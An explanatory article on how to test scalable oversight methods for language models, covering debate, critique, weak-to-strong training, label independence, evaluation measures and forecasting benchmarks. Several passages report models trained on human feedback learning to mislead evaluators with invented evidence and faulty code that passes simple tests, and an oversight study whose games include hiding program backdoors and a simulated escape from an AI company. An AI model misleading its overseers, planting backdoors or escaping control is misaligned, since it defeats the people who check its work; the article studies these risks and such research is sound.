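# Ground truth without human judgment for testing scalable oversight methods

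## What scalable oversight is and why human verdicts alone cannot test it

Developers of large language models shape how their systems behave largely through human judgment. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a model writes programs too long for a rater to check, or answers questions in a field the rater never studied, the ratings no longer reliably separate good answers from bad ones.

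Scalable oversight is the set of methods meant to keep supervision useful beyond that point. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman gives a more concrete aim, which is to get correct answers from language models to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Most of this work is still research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

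Each method involves a strong model, the more capable system under supervision, and usually a judge, the person or weaker model whose verdict the method should improve. To find out whether the verdict improved, a researcher needs a label for every test item, which is the answer recorded as correct.

### Four oversight methods

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone can still tell which side is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debate did better in early experiments where the debaters could read a story hidden from the judge, but its advantage shrinks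 or disappears when everyone sees the same material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay people read debates about unfamiliar technologies, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

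In assisted critique, a model writes down what is wrong with an answer, and the judge reads the objections before deciding. Such critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invent flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a hybrid of critique and debate on programming problems and grid puzzles. The hybrid helped the weaker judge in three of five model pairings, mainly by stopping it from endorsing wrong answers, and one critique with no rebuttals gave almost all of the benefit. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) asked people to critique critiques. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering directly to 83% for people comparing two answers and 91% for people comparing two critiques. Some of that gain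 comes from effort alone, since a majority vote among direct answers, with the same total effort, already reached 82%.

Weak-to-strong training changes the strong model rather than what the judge reads. A weaker model (the teacher) stands in for human supervisors and labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model (the student) trains on those labels. Collin Burns and colleagues found that the student can end up more accurate than its teacher. The idea is that the strong model may already represent the distinction the teacher is trying to make, so rough labels are enough to indicate which distinction matters, and the student need not copy the errors. The next section covers how to measure how much of the possible improvement the student achieves.

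Unsupervised elicitation drops the supervisor's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of labels that the strong model itself finds most coherent. Their algorithm starts from a handful of random labels (eight works well). It then picks an example, gives it the label the model considers likeliest in view of all the others, repairs any contradictions, and compares the new set of labels D with the old by the score

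U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by giving every item the same label. The algorithm keeps changes that raise the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

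The method can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. When the researchers made up a personal preference for poems containing the word "sun", the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test sets make this whole family of methods look better than it is, because truth is the most conspicuous feature in them, the training examples are balanced and every item has a definite answer. The paper introduces datasets that lack these properties, and no technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

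### The circularity

All of these methods exist because judges make mistakes. If a researcher scores a method by how often its verdicts match those of human evaluators, the method loses a point for correcting an evaluator's mistake and gains one for repeating it.

An experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues has numbers that show how bad this can get. The task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written, and the labels came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and the unsupervised method 80%. Now imagine that the bloggers' reports had never existed and the annotators' verdicts had served as the answer key. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the method and the key agree when both are right or both are wrong:

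0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

A flawless method would score 60% against that key, only ten points more than random guessing, while a system that imitated the annotators, errors included, would score 100%. Independence is also an optimistic assumption. A model that has learned from human writing probably shares some human misconceptions, and each shared misconception raises its agreement with the annotators.

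The same paper also has a task where the circularity is harder to see. To test judgments of which chatbot reply is more helpful and harmless, the researchers counted as correct whichever reply a majority of four people preferred. Their method matched the panel's preferences better than a model trained on labels from single annotators, but the test could not have revealed an error that most of the panel shared. That may be acceptable when the whole point of a task is to please people, because the panel then has no further fact to get wrong, but oversight research mostly concerns tasks where such a fact exists.

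Replacing the human evaluator with a language model does not help. After months of running automated improvement loops in which one model graded the work of others, Wahi (2026) concludes in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a judge which both grades and defines correctness "cannot be checked against anything at all". Wahi acknowledges having done something similar in a benchmark of code quality, where senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories and a model tuned to their scores scored the other 39.

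### How far approval and correctness come apart

The circularity would matter less if human approval closely matched the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the two matched before and after a model was trained on human feedback. In one task, readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens. In the other, computing students had ten minutes to judge the model's solution to a programming problem and could run their own tests. The study compared these verdicts with separate labels, which came from several readers with no time limit for the story questions and from an average of 34 prewritten tests per program for the programming problems.

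Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In the set-up that used preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies, approval rose 9.4 points, correctness fell 1.8 points, and the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 47% to 70%. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) later described the approval and correctness figures as a "performance illusion". The trained models had become better at citing selective or invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. An evaluation based only on approval would have counted every training run as a success.

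The models in that study were small and are now outdated, with about seven billion parameters, so the exact figures should not carry over to current systems. The researchers rewarded programs for passing only the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot wrote only two or three simple tests per program. That choice could have contributed to the result, but the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment did not need a reward constructed this way. Other evidence supports the study's finding. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts work by Sharma and colleagues on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters tended to favour replies that matched their own beliefs, and optimising for those preferences sometimes made replies less truthful.

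Giving evaluators more time may not make their verdicts reliable, because seeing a strong model's answer seems to bias even a careful check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers about twenty minutes of online research for each of 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right (it was right 75% of the time). After their research they were more confident in the model's answer than before, even where it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second wave did not eliminate this effect. The research was somewhat informative, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Yet final accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on whether participants also had a list of model-written points to check, and ten people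 who worked without AI reached 73%.

### Sandwiching

One response to this problem is to have experts judge the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues were the first to try, in a simplified form. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then use an oversight method to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or their writing. The experts grade the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, a group with no clinicians and no access to the medical literature tries to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then check whether it does.

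This separates the people who judge from the people who supply the labels, which avoids the circularity as long as the experts know more than the judges. The first trial used plain conversation with a chatbot as the oversight method and existing answer keys in place of experts. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the best version of the model alone 66%, and people with the model 75%. On questions about stories, with a five-minute limit, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. Estimated scores were 90% for experts on MMLU and 94% for readers with unlimited time on the story questions.

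Those results are probably weaker than they look. The researchers told participants the right answer after every question, which no real overseer could expect, and excluded two of the ten participants because they did too well unaided. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have prompted the longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when one knows and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its user can. In a new experiment with questions chosen to be outside participants' knowledge, people with a chatbot scored 71%, below the 75% the chatbot scored alone.

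Even in a perfect sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. If the strong model is right about something the experts have wrong, a non-expert who draws out the correct answer is marked wrong. The test is therefore still circular, though the human judges are better qualified. There is also less and less room to test below the experts' level. When Elasky and colleagues looked for material in 2026, they found that most available benchmarks either had noisy labels or were saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. For some hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research, there may be no group of experts whose judgment is good enough to set the upper bound.

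### Independent labels

Testing oversight above the level of the best experts requires independent labels, meaning labels fixed by something other than an evaluator's opinion of the answer. One way to check whether a label is independent is to ask whether a more persuasive argument from the strong model could have changed it. Such an argument could have changed a rater's verdict, but not a thermometer reading or last year's election result.

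| Source | What fixes the answer | When it arrives | Where people still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved forecasts | An event after the question was asked | Days to years later | Wording the question, choosing the source that settles it, ruling on unclear cases |
| Later outcomes | A consequence of a decision or claim, such as a patient's recovery or a failed replication | Months to decades later | Deciding which consequence counts, and which cases go far enough to have one |
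| Records | A document or measurement made for another purpose | Usually before the test | Writing the entry, choosing which entries to use |
| Self-reports | A statement by someone with direct knowledge, such as a blogger's own gender | Usually before the test | Remembering, and telling the truth |
| Provenance | How someone made, altered or obtained the item, such as a bug planted in a program | When the item is made | Choosing what to plant or alter, and how |
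| Machine checks | A proof checker, a test suite or a simulation | Seconds to days after the answer | Writing the formal statement, the tests or the simulator's rules |

Every row depends on some human choices. Somebody wrote the tests that exposed the faulty programs in the 2024 study, and a careless set would have missed more of them. But people normally make these choices, unlike verdicts, without looking at the strong model's answer, so a persuasive answer cannot sway them. The choices can still be wrong, and so can the labels. In one system Wahi describes, the software that loaded contract reviewers' decisions flipped some of them, and the model used to improve the instructions deleted correct compliance rules to match the corrupted labels.

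## Choosing the claim to test and the measure that fits it

An independent label shows which answer to a question is correct, but what a test should compare depends on what the oversight method is for. People who say that debate or assisted critique "works" may mean any of six things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

| Claim | Labels a test needs | Comparison arms |
|---|---|---|
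| The judge becomes more accurate | Any labels more reliable than the judge | The judge alone; the strong model alone; the judge with one-sided advice |
| The method recovers the strong model's full ability | Enough labels to train on as well as to test on | The weak supervisor; the strong model trained on weak supervision; the strong model trained on true labels |
| Honest answers beat dishonest ones | A true answer and a plausible false one for every question | The same model arguing for each answer in turn |
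| The benefit persists as the human-model gap widens | Labels across a wide range of difficulty | Several judges, each paired with several strong models |
| The benefit holds above the best human | Independent labels | The best available people, unaided; the strong model alone |
| The method survives a strong model that tries to mislead | Labels the strong model cannot influence | The model answering normally; the same model instructed or trained to deceive the judge |

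### Accuracy of the judge

The most common measure is the accuracy gain over the unaided judge:

accuracy gain = accuracy of the judge with the method − accuracy of the judge alone

Most of the difficulty is in the other arms of the experiment. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran a fairly complete set of them in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Judge models answered alone, after a consultant argued for a side picked at random, after a consultant argued for the side it preferred, and after a debate. Debate beat random consultancy on every task. But a random consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so random consultancy is easy to beat, as the researchers acknowledge. Compared with the judge alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't.

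Letting the consultant choose its side removes that handicap, but current models usually choose correctly, so a judge who simply believes them does well. Kenton and colleagues found that these consultants convinced judges about equally often whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. A test therefore also needs to measure the strong model's accuracy on its own. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants who used a chatbot did worse than the chatbot did alone. If their results had been compared only with a low enough score for unaided participants, the chatbot's help would have looked like a success.

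Accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill when most of the answers under review are right. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, the best answering model solved 73.7% of the problems, so a judge that approved all of that model's answers would be 73.7% accurate. The paper therefore uses macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's approvals that are deserved) with recall (the share of correct answers that the judge approves). Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect answers. The judge that approves everything would score 0.85 for correct answers, 0 for incorrect ones and 0.42 overall.

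The same experiments suggest adding an arm that records the critic's own verdicts. Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% when a critic took part. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the check takes little extra work.

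### Performance gap recovered

A gain of five points is impressive if the strong model is only six points better than the judge, and modest if it is forty points better. Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the gain on that scale:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). There, "weak" is the score of a small model trained on true labels, "method" is the score of a large model (the student) trained on the small model's predictions, and "ceiling" is the score of the same large model trained on true labels. With scores of 60%, 75% and 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT reply people would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of it.

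PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted images, which makes PGR negative. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students learned to predict human preferences from weak labels. With the best training method, they beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on familiar data, which puts PGR above 1. On unfamiliar data, they trailed a model trained on true labels from the new domain by 5.45 points, of which only 0.23 came from the weak labels and the rest from the change of domain. A PGR figure therefore means little unless one knows which data the ceiling model trained on.

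The ceiling requires true labels, and Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have these for tasks that people cannot evaluate, so PGR is a tool for research on tasks with known answers. Automated research agents have already begun to optimise PGR directly, which makes flaws in those answers more harmful. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their set-up may be easier than the real problem. Future models may represent human behaviour so well that they readily copy human mistakes, whereas a large model today may not readily represent a small model's mistakes. Today's models have also read a great deal of human-level work on the tasks in question, while nobody has written superhuman work for a future model to read.

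### Agent score difference

A judge who believes everything the strong model says will do well on accuracy and PGR as long as the model is usually right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this arrangement OpenTrust. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would beat most methods that rely on a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. The paper proposes a different measure, the agent score difference (ASD):

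ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the strong model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two numbers come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, ASD is about 0.29. A positive score means the model does better by arguing for the truth, which matters if developers plan to reward the model according to the judge's verdicts. For OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

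The logarithmic version of ASD depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge who assigns probability 0.02 to a true answer and 0.005 to a false one gets the same ASD (about 1.39) as a judge who assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, although the first judge accepts neither answer. The paper's experiment used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)) and gives those two judges scores of 0.03 and 1.2.

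The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer that a model had written. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, argued. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format, compared with 1.235 for the judge alone and 1.229 for a single one-sided argument. Consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate's lead over the judge alone is smaller when expressed as probabilities. When both debaters speak at once, p(false) is 1 − p(true), so the scores correspond to an average probability of about 0.85 on the right answer, compared with 0.81 for the judge alone.

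Consultancy's very low score is more surprising. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the prompts also differed, since only the consultants were told that their arguments did not have to be correct. Using this measure also means assuming that a model told to argue for a falsehood does so about as well as one that deceives without being told to.

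### The three measures on one small data set

Suppose a test has 20 two-choice questions, ten on chemistry and ten on law. The judge alone gets five right in each subject. The strong model gets seven right in chemistry and all ten in law. Training it on true labels would not raise these scores, so they are also the ceiling. The researchers compare debate with two other methods. Under "trust", the judge accepts whatever the strong model answers. Under "advice", the strong model argues for the answer it prefers and the judge decides.

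ASD requires the strong model to argue for both answers to every question. Suppose that under advice the judge accepts 16 of the 20 true answers (all ten in chemistry and six in law) and 14 of the 20 false ones (all ten in chemistry and four in law). In debate the judge hears both sides and picks the true answer 14 times and the false one six times. If the judge gives every accepted answer a probability of 0.8 and every rejected one 0.2, an accepted answer scores log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39 higher than a rejected one. Average ASD is then 1.39 × (16 − 14)/20 = 0.14 for advice and 1.39 × (14 − 6)/20 = 0.55 for debate.

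| Method | Chemistry | Law | Accuracy gain | PGR, averaged over subjects | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 5/10 | 5/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust | 7/10 | 10/10 | 35 points | 1.0 | 0 |
| Advice | 7/10 | 6/10 | 15 points | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Debate | 5/10 | 9/10 | 20 points | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The three methods rank differently on each measure. Trust scores highest on accuracy and PGR, but on ASD it is no better than the judge alone. Trust is the better choice for someone who has good reason to think the strong model is honest and only wants correct answers, while debate is better for someone who will use the verdicts to train the model.

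Advice overtakes debate on PGR because it closes the whole gap in chemistry, where the gap is only two questions. If the researchers pool all 20 questions before dividing, PGR is 3/7 for advice and 4/7 for debate, so debate leads again, as it does on accuracy. With one weak score and one ceiling, PGR is the accuracy gain divided by a constant, so it can reorder methods only when someone averages it over tasks with different gaps. The tasks with the narrowest gaps then have the most influence on the average, so publishing the size of each gap alongside it is useful.

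### Wider gaps and misleading models

A gain measured with one judge and one strong model may disappear when the strong model improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many models play four games, both as overseers and as adversaries, and gave each model an Elo rating (the system used in chess) for each role. An overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

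so an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. What matters is how fast each role's rating rises with general ability. In debate on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at winning. When the game was to hide a backdoor in a program, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The study then estimated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger successor, would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. The answer was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company, with lower rates for stronger systems.

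The labels behind these four figures differ in quality. The rules of Mafia determine who won, an answer key settles the debates, and running the program shows whether a backdoor works. In the simulated escape, another language model decides whether the AI got out. The scale of general ability comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, so human approval also affects the test.

Other evidence on widening gaps is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Burns and colleagues found that PGR on chess puzzles fell as the student grew. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models answer, resists deception better as the gap widens. Peer prediction runs without labels, but researchers still need them to check whether the answers it rewarded were true.

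To test whether a method withstands deception, researchers usually tell the strong model to argue for a falsehood. This is easy to do, but it may miss the deception that training produces. In Wen and colleagues' RLHF study, models became better at misleading evaluators without being told to, because they were rewarded for the evaluators' approval. A more demanding test would train the strong model against the judge, then compare the judge's verdicts with labels that the training never used. It should also allow two debaters to cooperate against the judge, which Engels and colleagues leave out of scope.

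Theory can go further than experiments here, under assumptions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims and states which are true, and the other picks one to attack. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support some assumption, and the first debater counts 66 in favour. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not, and an opponent who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the debater had counted only 50, one mistake would overturn the claim and the opponent would have to check all 50, so the protocol rules out arguments that fragile.

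The debate continues inside the chosen sub-claim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge. The proof treats that person's judgment as an oracle, so it gives no guarantee when people get the simple questions wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that experts will still disagree on some of those questions, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. An empirical test of "honest beats dishonest" should therefore have labels for the sub-claims as well as for the original question.

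### Conditions for a superhuman claim

A test can show that oversight works above the level of the best people only if three conditions hold. The labels must be independent of human judgment, which rules out an answer key based on experts' opinions. Somebody must have measured how well people do on the same items. The strong model must beat those people by more than chance would explain, since otherwise there is no gap between human and model performance for the oversight method to bridge. When these conditions hold, the method's verdicts must also beat the human baseline.

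Researchers often skip the second condition. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks for models that read images, and found a human baseline in 49 of them. Only one stated a time limit for the people tested. A fair baseline also gives people the same information as the model. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), PhD students specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes of UK Employment Tribunal claims from the same case summaries and claim descriptions that the models received. The labels came from an expert who had read the full judgments. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed language benchmarks and found such serious flaws in the data and the comparisons that the evidence couldn't show whether models had outperformed people.

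Without independent labels, the rate at which annotators agree still puts an upper bound on their accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent or tend to coincide, both are right at least a² of the time, so a cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate. For example, annotators who agree on 81% of items can be at most 90% accurate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) also uses agreement to bound the probability that a model outperforms the average annotator. However, oversight research needs a comparison with the best annotator, who may be much more accurate than the average one.

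The blog-post task from the previous section nearly meets these conditions. Extending its result to the best humans would require finding people unusually good at the task, perhaps linguists, and testing them on the same posts.

### Whether the model knows the answer

A correct label can show that a model's answer is true, but not that the model knew it, because the model may have reached the answer by luck or through a shortcut. Writers on oversight still often describe these results in terms of what the strong model knows. Burns and colleagues, for example, suggest reading the PGR ceiling as "everything the strong model knows". Training on true labels may also teach the model something new, which would put the ceiling above its original knowledge.

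Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition of knowledge that researchers can measure. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, use the model to score each one, and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the classifier gives a higher K than any score based on output, the model has hidden knowledge. On about 1,700 factual questions, K was on average 40% higher with the classifier, ranging from 14% higher for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

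That is fairly strong evidence that a model can hold information it fails to express, but getting it took much more than an answer key. The classifier learned from labelled examples, and some of its success may come from combining clues that the model never combines. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines how much of such a gap requires access to the model's internals. In its experiments, the correct verdict was lost only at the last step before the answer, so a better way of reading the output might recover much of what was lost. A claim that an oversight method draws out information the model holds needs evidence of this kind as well as labels.

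### Debate against disagreement resolution

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much a result can depend on which conditions are compared. It tested debate against a protocol in which two models try to settle their disagreement together. In each round, both models look for the premise or step on which they differ, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

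The questions came from three expert-level multiple-choice datasets (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam). The researchers kept the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two models started with the right answer. The two model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Arm | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Coin flip between the two models' answers | 50% |
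| Judge reading two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. Comparing them with the judge alone makes both protocols look better than they are, because the judge alone had to choose among all the options, while a judge who hears two models, one of them right, chooses between only two. Choosing between those two at random would have been as accurate as debate. Always believing the stronger model would have been more accurate on average than disagreement resolution, although the GLM and Kimi pair did slightly better together (67.6%) than Kimi did alone (64.9%).

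The judge also had little effect on the result. The two models nearly always agreed in the end, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini adopted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. With more capable judges, the advantage reversed and debate scored about three points higher.

These questions can support only the claim about the judge's accuracy, out of the six, and only for a selected set of cases. An overseer in practice would not have the answer key needed to pick out the disagreements in which one side is right. Because experts wrote the key, the test cannot measure performance above theirs. It also provides no evidence about deception, because Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably.

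### Which labels suit which claim

The matrix below includes expert answers for comparison with the independent sources because they are the obvious choice for many tests. A grade of "good" means that a source can supply suitable labels with ordinary care, and "limited" means that an obstacle is likely. For example, an honest forecast can turn out wrong, so a single event is a poor guide to which debater was honest. Later outcomes are also slow to arrive and often exist for only some cases. A faulty program can pass its tests, and a deceptive model will look for such programs. The grades apply only to the labels. A claim about performance above the best human also needs a measured baseline and a strong model that beats it.

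| Source of labels | More accurate judge | Full ability recovered | Honest beats dishonest | Wider gap | Above the best human | Misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | Good | Good | Good | Limited | None | Good |
| Resolved forecasts | Good | Limited | Limited | Limited | Good | Limited |
| Later outcomes | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Good | Limited |
| Records | Good | Good | Good | Limited | Good | Good |
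| Self-reports | Good | Limited | Limited | Limited | Good | Limited |
| Provenance | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Machine checks | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Limited |

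## Forecasting questions that have resolved

A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet, and the outcome later provides the label. These labels are therefore about as independent of human judgment as labels can be. Their weakness is that a single outcome depends partly on luck. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and in those cases a forecaster who correctly said 70% scores worse than one who gave a lower probability.

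### From question to label

A question writer has to choose the wording, the time at which forecasting closes, the source that will decide the answer and the scoring rule. Metaculus, a forecasting website, describes these choices in unusual detail in its report on a spring 2026 tournament for AI systems (bots). One question asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026. The wording specified the fuel, the unit and the month, and the answer was later determined from US Energy Information Administration figures to be $4.103 a gallon.

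Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it an hour and a half later. Ten professional forecasters (Pros), whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site, had three days to forecast each of the 100 questions they shared with the bots. The site hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, including one from the Pros' set that was too ambiguous to resolve.

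The answer format can also reward something other than forecasting skill. On numeric questions, forecasters submit a probability curve. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as Airbus's deliveries in a month, some bots used the programming interface to put all their probability on whole numbers. People couldn't do this because they had to enter their curves on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a format with separate outcomes.

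### What the scores measure

Researchers usually score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. If q is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the true probability is p, the forecast scores (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. On average that gives

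expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's error, and p(1 − p) is the amount chance adds to the average score, even for a perfect forecast. With p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22 on average and a perfect forecast scores 0.21, so most of the score comes from chance. The 0.01 difference would reach twice its standard error with about 340 independent questions like this.

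When two forecasters answer the same questions, the p(1 − p) term is the same for both and cancels out of the expected difference between their scores. Scores from different question sets are much harder to compare. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

An average Brier score also favours some kinds of skill over others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but guesses on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, a lower and therefore better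 score. By the same arithmetic, an oversight method that helps judges foresee unlikely disasters could rank below one that improves their forecasts of close elections.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, doesn't reflect confidence, so it doesn't change if a debate moves a judge from 0.55 to 0.95 and the event happens. Calibration measures whether events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and it can penalise useful forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, has worse calibration because 20% of those forecasts came true. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than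 the Brier score does. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

### How AI compares with people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani et al., 2025) is a benchmark whose questions have no known answer when forecasters submit their predictions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and conflict counts, and half are "market questions" from prediction platforms. The human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

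In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One-sided tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results. The institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warns that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024.

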